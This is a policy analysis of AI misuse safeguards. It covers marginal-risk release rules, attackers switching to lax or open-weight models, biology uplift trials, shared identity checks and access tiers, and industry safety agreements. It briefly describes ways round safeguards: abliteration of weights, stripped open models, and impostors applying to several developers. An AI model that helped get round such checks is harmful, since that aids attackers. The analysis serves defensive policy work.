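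One developer's caution can spread to others in the same way. When Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November, the best open-weight model stayed the same. A DeepSeek model as capable as Qwen4-Max would therefore be more likely to fall into L2 or L3 than if Alibaba had published the weights.

### How a comparative standard can climb

DeepSeek's L1 works much like a marginal-risk rule, under which a developer judges a model by the danger it adds to what is already available. In the strict form of the rule, a new model may be as dangerous as the most dangerous one already available but no more, so developers who follow it never raise the maximum.

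Many developers would want some tolerance, because they release a model to offer something better than its rivals do. Let D₀ be the danger of the most dangerous model available at the start, and let each new release exceed the current maximum by a fraction t. After n releases the maximum is

Dₙ = D₀ × (1 + t)ⁿ

If each release may be up to 5% more dangerous than the last, and every release uses the full allowance, the maximum danger rises 28% after five releases (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28) and more than doubles after 15. Twelve developers each releasing two models a year would more than triple it in a year (1.05²⁴ ≈ 3.2).

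Nobody can measure danger precisely enough to enforce a 5% limit, so a strict rule can still drift upwards. Even scores for general ability, such as Epoch AI's for Kimi K2.6, have wide margins of error. A developer with such results could honestly believe that its model only matched the best available when it was actually more capable. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, because the developers that most underestimated their own models would be the most likely to publish.

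A fixed starting point prevents the climb. If every release had to stay within 5% of the level on a fixed date, the maximum could never rise more than 5% above that level, however many releases followed. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has this advantage. DeepSeek's red lines could also act as a ceiling for L2 and L3 models, if the company does not move them when a model comes close.

A marginal-risk rule compares a new model with those already available, so it cannot settle whether a company should release the first model that can, say, guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The company has to decide by an absolute standard or by none. Once it has released the model, every other developer can release an equally dangerous one without breaking a strict marginal-risk rule. The company that is most permissive, or that most underestimates the danger, therefore sets the baseline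 for everyone else. If the first model is hosted, its operator can repair the filters and lower the baseline again, but publishing the weights raises it permanently.

A sound marginal-risk rule would compare a new model with what attackers can already obtain. A hosted model may be able to attack web browsers but refuse nearly everyone who asks it to. If another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, attackers gain an ability they could not easily get before, even though that ability already existed. Moonshot's aim not to extend the cyber frontier with open weights does not meet this standard, because its reference point is the best hosted models.

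DeepSeek's three tiers handle the problem better, but the middle tier, L2, is wide. On the July ExploitBench figures, it would have run from Kimi K3's 32% to the leading American models' average of 76%. A model scoring 70% would have more than doubled the best open-weight result without reaching the strictest tier. It would still have needed the committee's approval, so much would depend on how firmly the committee applied the red lines.

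### The case for relaxing, and the reply

The argument for marginal-risk rules is serious. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, a careful developer's safeguards no longer stop him, but they still use computing power and block legitimate work. Some of the blocked customers will leave for the lax developer, which then earns more money while fewer people use well-monitored models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's related argument that a lab can lose ground to competitors if it alone limits its development of more capable models.

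The argument is right about a single developer facing a lax rival that will never change. It fails when several developers use it, because each one's weak safeguards give the others an excuse for theirs. Suppose that B and C both respond to A by lowering their safeguards to match, so that all three cost $100 to defeat. A then repairs its safeguards, which now cost $10,000 to defeat. The group's protection would have risen to $1,000 if B and C had kept their original safeguards, but it stays at $100. B and C can each say, truthfully, that an attacker they refused would go to the other. Neither gains by strengthening its safeguards first, like the groups stuck at low effort in the minimum-effort game.

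OpenAI's clause partly avoids this trap, because two developers cannot each be more protective than the other. The one with the weaker safeguards could no longer use the clause to justify them and would have to improve. But its rival might have lowered its own safeguards to just above that level, so the first improvement could be very small, and restoring the original standards could take many steps.

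The editor of Transformer worried about this reasoning after DeepSeek released V3.2. He thought the model itself was probably not dangerous, but he feared that apparently untested Chinese releases would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners too, on the grounds that one more dangerous model would make little difference. Chinese companies can point to American releases for the same excuse, since DeepSeek's policy uses the leading hosted models as one of its reference points.

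A developer that relaxes its safeguards could limit the damage by doing so only for the abilities that the rival's model already offers. It could also set a date on which its old safeguards return unless it can show again that the rival's model is still the easier option. OpenAI's four conditions include no such date.

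## Are one developer's strong safeguards worthless if another is lax?

A developer that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's are weaker assumes that anyone it refuses will get the same help from the rival. This is an argument from replaceability: if somebody else will supply what you withhold, withholding it changes nothing. Arms dealers have long defended their sales in the same way. The argument holds for a given attacker if four things are true:

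- He knows that a less guarded model exists.
- Switching to it costs him little.
- It is capable enough for what he wants to do.
- The refusal did not expose him.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay about open models, makes a version of this case by arguing that guardrails like those Anthropic trains into Claude offer little or no defence in open models. If all four premises held for every attacker, a careful developer's safeguards would achieve nothing against deliberate misuse.

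### Testing the premises

Professional hackers probably know their options, but terrorists may not. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative organisations that avoid experiments because a failed one can destroy them. They usually adopt technology once it is on general sale. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, which draws on interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members, reports that the group has relied on the major frontier systems since 2023, for example to study its failed attacks. A former commander said they valued AI for its accuracy, which is a reason to prefer the best-known models over an obscure download.

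Tech Against Terrorism has since tested more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the organization has so far found little evidence of extremists using models stripped of their safeguards. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who runs a model offline leaves little evidence.

Switching is easy for anyone who knows which models have weaker safeguards. Moving between hosted chatbots takes only a new account. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper puts the number of models on Hugging Face without safeguards at 15,000, about twice his 2025 count. He estimates that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most. The largest models still need expensive hardware, so the cheapest option is often to switch to a weaker model.

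Whether the weaker model is good enough depends on the task and the date, and developers have started to test this before release. For its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection gave novices five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Each novice could use only one model, either Reflection's Beam or Moonshot's Kimi K3. The company wanted to know whether Beam would add to the danger K3 already posed.

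The sample was small and included a large outlier, so Reflection concluded only that neither model offers novices material help. Even that is a bold conclusion to draw from so few people, and a comparison between two models can't by itself show how much either one adds to a web search. No one checked whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

The argument's supporters most easily overlook its premise about exposure. Casper says that monitoring and quietly restricting users is "really helpful" once someone asks more than one or two questions about biological hazards. An attacker who tries a well-monitored model first may therefore lose their account or attract police attention before thinking to try another. However, monitoring catches only people who start with a monitored model.

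### An invented example

Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and several models could give it. The best-guarded model refuses them all. Its safeguards stop the 40 people who then give up, but 35 others move to a lax developer's hosted model and 25 run an open-weight model themselves.

A result like this is possible even when each premise of the argument from replaceability holds for most attackers. If 85% of attackers know of an alternative, 85% can switch to it easily, 85% escape notice, and these things are independent, about 61% get through (0.85³) and the safeguards stop the other 39%.

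If no other model can do the task for five months, the same safeguards stop all 100 during that time and 40 afterward. If the lax hosted developer later copied them, the number stopped would be between 40 and 75, depending on how many of its 35 users switched to an open-weight model.

Nobody has measured how many such people there are, or what share would give up, move to a hosted model or run their own. In the known cases, attackers persisted with guarded models and perhaps switched, but the cases don't show how common each response is. Some measurements support the five-month figure, but only for hacking, where it falls within AISI's range.

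Counting people also makes the safeguards look better than they are, because those who give up after one refusal are probably the least dangerous. The chances of success below are invented too.

| What the attacker does when refused | People | Chance that each succeeds with a model's help | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 40 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Moves to a lax hosted model | 35 | 3% | 1.05 |
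| Runs an open-weight model | 25 | 10% | 2.5 |

On these numbers, the safeguards stop 40% of the attackers but only about 10% of the expected attacks. They are much more useful while no alternative exists, because they then also hold back the 25 most capable people. But this only postpones those people's attacks unless something changes in the meantime.

### How much harm is at stake?

Safeguards can prevent only the harm that a model would add, so their value also depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June on the general danger from AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Respondents most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical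 infrastructure to be the cause, and ranked deliberate weaponisation by people lower.

Opinions differ most on biological weapons. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise and resources to make one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will supply the missing expertise. Byman and Subrahmanian answer that obtaining laboratories, materials and practical skill remains a serious obstacle, and that most terrorist groups have shown limited interest in such weapons. They worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake.

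*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of whether AI supplies the expertise. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers.

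Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. The tasks, which included growing human cells and producing a harmless virus, stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, such as cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, meaning AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62.

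The trial is good evidence that that summer's models did not turn novices into virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models were more accurate. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, described answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". If bad advice was a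 large part of the problem, more accurate models will remove that part.

The remaining barrier is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by working at a bench. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on it because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI managed the cell culture task, which the researchers had expected to be hard. However, nearly everyone failed the other tasks.

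The participants were also novices at getting useful answers out of AI, with four hours of training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the replies. It also cites a study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, though the tasks were computer-based.

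Some features of the trial point the other way. The laboratory was equipped, the materials were in stock, and participants did the steps separately, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain everything and combine the steps. A METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors says that studies this thorough often don't fit into commercial release cycles. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, the companies had released newer models.

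Open-weight models have since overtaken the mid-2025 models in general ability. If their knowledge of biology has kept pace, an attacker whom the best developers refuse can now get better advice from them than the advice that misled the trial's participants.

### Using the delay for defence

People who accept most of the replaceability argument can still value the months before an alternative appears. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, during which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare.

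Toner reasons that training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, but reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. Helping a novice attack a power grid requires a fixed level of ability, so permanently keeping it from attackers would require increasingly intrusive control over more and more people. She therefore accepts limited delays, such as keeping new models private at first, but only to lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts of dangerous abilities also lengthen it, because preparation can start earlier.

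Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want society to reduce the harm that a given AI ability causes once it has spread.

Preparation escapes the weakest-link problem in a way that one developer's safeguards cannot. The earlier formula gave the group's protection as min(c_i), the cost of getting help from the easiest capable model. Let d be the further cost that an attacker faces whichever model he uses, because the target has fixed its software or a supplier checks who is ordering DNA. Protection is then

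P = min(c_i) + d

In the example of developers A, B and C, raising d by $5,000 raises the protection by $5,000 no matter how lax A remains, as long as the models do not also help the attacker get past the new defence.

For hacking, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning for recovery. For biology, she lists screening DNA orders, more general vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Some of this work has begun. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defence, and Homeland Security News Wire reports that the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in November 2026.

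The main doubt is whether defenders can do enough in a few months. If they fix a share r of the remaining weaknesses each month, the share still open after T months is (1 − r)^T. After five months, 59% remain at a rate of 10% a month, and 17% remain at 30%. A browser maker that updates its users automatically can fix more than 30% a month, but a hospital with old equipment and few IT staff may not manage 10%. Vaccines and disease monitoring take years, so a buffer of a few months is much more useful for software than for biology.

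Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, agree that restrictions provide a few months' delay at most and that governments should invest in resilience. They consider restriction brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. They point out that the internet survived its early worms through better software and rewards for reporting flaws, without limits on who could own a computer, though the transition was painful.

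But they admit that their own remedy, resilience, requires legislators, agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, which the American federal government is bad at. They consider Project Glasswing and similar efforts insufficient because schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies remain exposed.

Toner has her own doubts, because someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, and several new threats could arrive at once if AI advances very fast.

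So the value of one developer's safeguards depends partly on defenders the developer does not control. In the invented example, if defenders use the five months to fix most of what the attackers would have exploited, the delay prevents attacks. If they do nothing, any protection comes only from the 40 people who gave up.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

In October 2026, Casper and several co-authors put some of these ideas in testable form. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI will happen. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI.

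Casper predicts that such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one. He thinks a developer that uses every available layer of protection can make a hosted model very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse. His forecast fits the weakest-link view, but he also assumes that strong safeguards work where developers apply them.

The clearest refutation would be a first major attack whose perpetrators got their essential help from a hosted model with strong refusals, filters and account monitoring. An attack would be harder to judge if it split the work between a well-guarded model and a weak one, or if AI gave only minor help.

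The prediction also needs a definition of "poorly safeguarded" set in advance. Otherwise, people may be tempted after an attack to call whichever model the attackers used poorly safeguarded, and no hosted model could count against the prediction. Published rankings such as FAR.AI's could supply a standard if they are recent enough and cover the right field.

Known smaller cases show the difficulty. Boko Haram used popular hosted assistants, and the Indian investigators' charge sheet for a November 2025 bombing in Delhi reportedly describes the main suspect using ChatGPT to learn about making a rocket, according to CSIS. These cases don't necessarily count against the prediction, because a model with excellent safeguards against biological weapons and advanced hacking could still be poorly guarded on conventional explosives.

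The evidence after an attack will probably be skewed as well. Investigators can demand a hosted model's logs, so they are more likely to trace an attack to a hosted model than to an open-weight one. This could make the prediction look wrong when it is right.

Casper said an open model might match the hacking ability of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol "by around Christmas", because open models have stayed about six months behind. AISI and CAISI have already compared open-weight and hosted models on the same hacking tests, so they could check his estimate early in 2027. If the best open-weight model still falls well short then, a careful developer's safeguards will have given defenders more time than Casper expected.

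## What would common identity checks and access tiers look like?

In the invented example of 100 refused attackers, 35 moved to a lax developer's hosted model. Developers of hosted models could make that move much harder if they agreed on what each kind of customer may do and told one another which customers they had removed for misuse. Currently, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each vet their own customers.

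### The programmes that exist

OpenAI's programme for security work began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now mostly called Daybreak. It has two levels: Blue for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and Red for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They show a government ID to the verification company Persona, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also log in with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder for a remote attacker to steal than a password. OpenAI announced that this rule would start on 1 September 2026 and later gave existing members until 1 October.

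Anthropic started with Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project's first 50 or so partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic also ran a separate vetting scheme with a single level of access. In October it split that scheme into three tiers, described in *Cyber Verification Program*, and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest.

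OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out terms for organisations that want to use its main models in the life sciences.

| Programme | Who may apply | Proof required | What it unlocks | Monitoring | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak | Blue: adults on a paid plan, organisations and governments. Red: organisations only | Individuals: government ID and a physical key. Organisations: details of their security work, with stricter checks for Red | Blue: fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. Red: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | OpenAI can still block or reroute requests. Approval brings no exemption from data retention | For individuals, weaker account security, an unsuitable plan or a policy decision |
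| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Defense Access: individuals and organisations. Red Team and Specialized Access: organisations only | Individuals: photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations: registration details, plus background checks and proof of their work for higher tiers | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with cyber safeguards that depend on the tier | Data retention and human review of automated safety flags, with some exemptions | Breaking Anthropic's policies, or serving customers without approval |
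| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission | Main OpenAI models for approved biology work | The organisation must oversee its own users and report suspected misuse within 24 hours | Any reason that OpenAI considers necessary for safety or security |

None of these tiers removes all restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage even in its highest tier. It also keeps its biology safeguards in place for customers approved for security work.

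Anthropic also has a biology programme. In August, it said its Fable models would continue to block professional biology queries while it worked with the US government on access for life scientists. These scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days by default.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to vetted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes their access as free of guardrails. According to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*, Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before a wider release, but gave no date for it.

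### Starting again with another company

The tiers sound alike but give access to different things. OpenAI gives an individual on its Blue tier fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but keeps the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. The same person could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access and get Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for security, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Honest researchers and impostors both have good reason to apply where they would get more access.

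An impostor rejected by one company can also apply to another. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, and OpenAI decides separately on anyone who applies there. Suppose every developer's check catches 80% of impostors, independently of the others. An impostor who tries three developers has a 49% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.8³), and one who tries six has a 74% chance. The real figures would probably be lower, because a forged passport that fails one check is likely to fail others.

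Intermediaries make it easier for users to hide who they are. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off a group of users over possible bioweapons research. One had used computers in the United States and an automatically generated account to reach Claude from a region Anthropic does not serve. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Anthropic could see the platform's traffic but knew much less about the people behind each request.

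Cloud companies also sell access to these models. Customers who want Anthropic's special tiers through a cloud company must link their cloud account and apply to Anthropic itself, which closes most of this gap. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support human review of safety flags, so Anthropic offers the tiers there only to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. OpenAI also offers some Daybreak models on Bedrock. When it introduced an earlier security model, the company said it might limit access through outside platforms where it could see less of the user, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

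Both companies forbid customers from reselling their special access, but both let approved firms build services on it. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work. Under OpenAI's partner programme, firms embed its models in their own security products. A person OpenAI has refused might therefore become a partner's customer, and how much they could do would depend on that partner's controls.

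### How a shared scheme could work

Suppose a security researcher tests hospital software for flaws and wants to use models from three companies. Today she would apply to each company separately. Under a shared scheme, she would prove her identity and occupation once, and all three companies would rely on the result.

The developers would first agree on common tiers, which they could define by task because the models change every few months. An open tier would cover reviewing one's own code and fixing known flaws, which OpenAI and Anthropic already allow without special approval. A defence tier would add malware analysis and tests of whether a reported flaw is real, and an attack tier would add writing working exploits for authorised tests. Anthropic's highest tier, for work on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, could remain limited to a small group that the companies review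 by hand. Biology would need its own tiers, because someone's skill in testing networks is no evidence of how they would use advice on viruses.

Researchers have also proposed tiered schemes. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) describe one with three tiers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, has drawn up a framework for managed access to biological tools.

Next, the developers would set the minimum proof for each tier. Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access offer a starting point. An established testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report or client reference. Independent bodies issue several of these documents, so a developer does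 not have to rely on the firm's own claims. Any developer could set stricter requirements than the common minimum, but none could attract customers with looser ones.

An independent verifier would then check Inês's documents and issue a credential, a short digital statement that she qualifies for the defence tier until a certain date. The verifier signs it with a secret code that nobody else has, and anyone can check that the signature is genuine. The credential would be tied to her physical key, so a thief could not use a copy without the key. When she opens an account, the developer checks the signature, the date and that her key is present, without needing to see her passport.

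The developers would also need a shared list of people they had removed for misuse, as banks and online platforms already have in their own fields. The verifier could give each developer a different number for Inês. If one developer removed her for serious misuse, it would report its number to the verifier, which would warn the others using their own numbers for her. The developers could not use these numbers to compare customer lists, because only the verifier could tell which ones belong to the same person.

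OpenAI removes individuals from Daybreak if they switch off the required account security. That justifies suspending them, but it is a poor reason for Anthropic to turn them away. A sensible shared list would therefore include only confirmed misuse, and each entry would give the type of misuse, the date and an expiry date.

Credentials would have to expire too, since people change jobs and firms change owners. A yearly check might be enough for most users, with an earlier one if Inês lost her key or changed employers. OpenAI's biology terms already require organisations to report material changes to the information in their applications.

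Finally, a shared scheme would need an appeals process. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed some people from Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process, then asked them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Those people could still go to another company, but under a shared scheme the same fault could shut them out of every company in it.

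A shared identity check would shut more honest applicants out of all three companies. Suppose each check wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, independently of the others. With three separate checks, only one honest applicant in 8,000 fails all of them (0.05³). With one check that binds all three companies, one in 20 does. The single check also cuts the impostor's chance of getting in from 49% to 20%. A good appeal process would reduce wrongful refusals without letting in many more impostors. It would need reviewers who did not make the original decision, a written reason and a deadline. Applicants could keep lower-tier access during the appeal, as Anthropic already allows while it reviews applications for its higher tiers.

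### Objections and possible answers

Privacy advocates would object that such a scheme creates a register of people who do sensitive work. A hostile government would like to know who tests hospital security or studies dangerous viruses. The verifier could lower this risk by deleting copies of documents after the check and keeping only the code numbers, but appeals would then be harder to settle. The credential also doesn't keep prompts private, since the developers retain them and may read them.

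False matches would be common if the developers compared only names and dates of birth. If they checked 100,000 honest applicants against the list and one in 1,000 matched by accident, there would be 100 false matches. If 50 people on the list also applied under their own names, two-thirds of all matches would be false. Comparing passport numbers and live photographs would avoid most of these errors, though passport numbers would not match if someone on the list had a new passport. Staff should therefore respond to a match by reviewing the application more closely, not by rejecting it.

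A physical key protects Inês from a thief on another continent, but it does not stop her from lending or selling it. Organisations have the same problem with their employees. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25, and requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices for both. OpenAI asks for someone responsible for insider threats in its biology terms. These rules should stop casual sharing, but an employee who decides to misuse approved access will pass every identity check, and only monitoring is likely to catch them.

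A common scheme could also violate competition law. In the United States, an agreement among competitors to refuse a particular customer can count as an illegal boycott, and a smaller security company that lost access to every leading model would have a strong reason to sue. The developers would face less legal risk if they shared only facts about confirmed misuse and each decided for itself what to do. That would weaken the scheme, since a lax developer could ignore what the others shared. A law that permitted or required narrow sharing would give developers more certainty.

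Small and foreign defenders could lose the most. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders already face high refusal rates from the leading models, and the special tiers do not reach all of them. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. When Anthropic assesses applications, it considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It also reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government. Export controls can interrupt access even after approval, as when American controls made Mythos 5 unavailable until the government let Anthropic restore it for a set of US organisations.

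Some of these limits are reasonable, since a government might well force a local company to share its account. But a shared scheme could turn one developer's caution about a country into a ban by all of them. To prevent this, the developers could keep refusals based on location off the shared list and recognise verifiers in many countries. Applicants might then look for the most lenient verifier, which would recreate the weakest-link problem among verifiers. The developers could audit the verifiers and drop any whose customers often turned out to be impostors.

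Honest researchers might also decide the checks aren't worth the trouble and use a model that requires no vetting, such as Kimi K3. The number of defenders who have moved to such models is unknown, but delays clearly give them a reason to. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer. A single credential accepted by several developers would save most of the repeated paperwork. This gives even a company that cares little about the shared list a practical reason to support the scheme.

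For hosted models, the remaining weakness is that some developers may not take part. A scheme that included only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave out nine of the twelve frontier developers. It could still work well for an ability that only those three companies' models had.

### What identity checks cannot reach

Identity checks do not work on a downloaded model, and neither do filters or monitoring. A developer could require a credential before the download, but one approved person could then copy the file for everyone else. Cloud companies could check the customers who rent their computers, but not people who run the model on their own hardware.

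A shared scheme would be most useful for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. The credential would take time to set up, but the developers could then use it for each new model from the day of release, and verified defenders could work with the strongest models before open-weight models catch up.

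## Can developers hold one another to a minimum by agreement?

A common credential works only among developers that agree on a minimum and keep to it. Since 2024, frontier developers have made several joint safety promises. Of the twelve developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all four agreements below, and five have joined none.

| Agreement | Frontier developers that joined | Missing | Main promise |
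|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi | Publish limits on severe risk and stay within them |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Mistral, xAI and the six Chinese developers | Share information about jailbreaks and threats |
| White House accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Mistral and the six Chinese developers | Monitor models and bring in an outside auditor |
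| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI and the six Chinese developers | Build a common framework for testing models |

### What the developers promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining which risks they would not accept. Four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. Mistral and Z.ai both signed, but METR's December 2025 count of companies with published policies included neither. Z.ai has since written a risk framework with Concordia AI. Anthropic published its policy on time, then dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. The signatories had set up no body that could rule on whether this broke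 the agreement.

The Frontier Model Forum, a standing organisation with a staff, lists six members on its *Membership* page: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The news listed in its *Publications* up to September 2026 includes no new member since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a company must have a track record of safety to join. This condition protects the Forum's reputation, but it also tends to keep out the developers whose safeguards most need to improve.

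According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page, its members agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about flaws in their models, including jailbreaks. They also share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, confirmed in testimony to Congress that this channel is private (Meserole (2026)), so outsiders can't tell how much members share or how quickly they fix the flaws they learn about. The Forum's public reports are more informative but set no minimum. Its 2025 report on safeguards describes what members do and where each method fails, and adds that some methods will not suit every model.

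The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has more members. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of its text. Under the accord, each company should run internal controls, appoint a team to check them, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

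The accord addresses misuse only indirectly. Its controls should monitor models' "capabilities and alignment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but none of its four layers mentions refusals, filters, jailbreaks or checks on customers. A company could carefully measure how much information about nerve agents its model can provide, release the model with weak filters, and still argue that it had complied.

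Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by then. These dates are the most concrete result of the accord so far. However, the only purpose the White House named for the controls was to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which is a problem of control rather than misuse. Each company may also still be free to choose its own minimum.

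The Paris Declaration of 9 November deals with misuse more directly. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They committed to common methods for testing models, particularly for misuse in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. The developers among them also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing.

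Hugging Face also signed. It hosts thousands of models whose safeguards users have removed, so it could help reduce this danger, but the declaration does not require it to. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the United States nor China signed, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

### What a working minimum needs

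An agreement can hold a lax developer to a minimum only if it has a test that everyone knows in advance, a tester the developer doesn't control, published results, and a consequence for failing. Without a stated test, the developer can claim to comply whatever its model does. If it picks a friendly tester, it can pass a weak examination. If the results stay private, rivals can't tell whether it failed, and if failing has no consequence, they have no way to act on what they know.

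Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* finds most of these elements missing from the White House accord, which sets no auditor qualifications, testing method, duty to publish or penalty. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could both meet the commitment with reviews of very different rigour. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or agreed to leave a major risk out of its review. Desai's company sells such assessments, so it would benefit from strict rules about who may carry them out, but the objection is sound.

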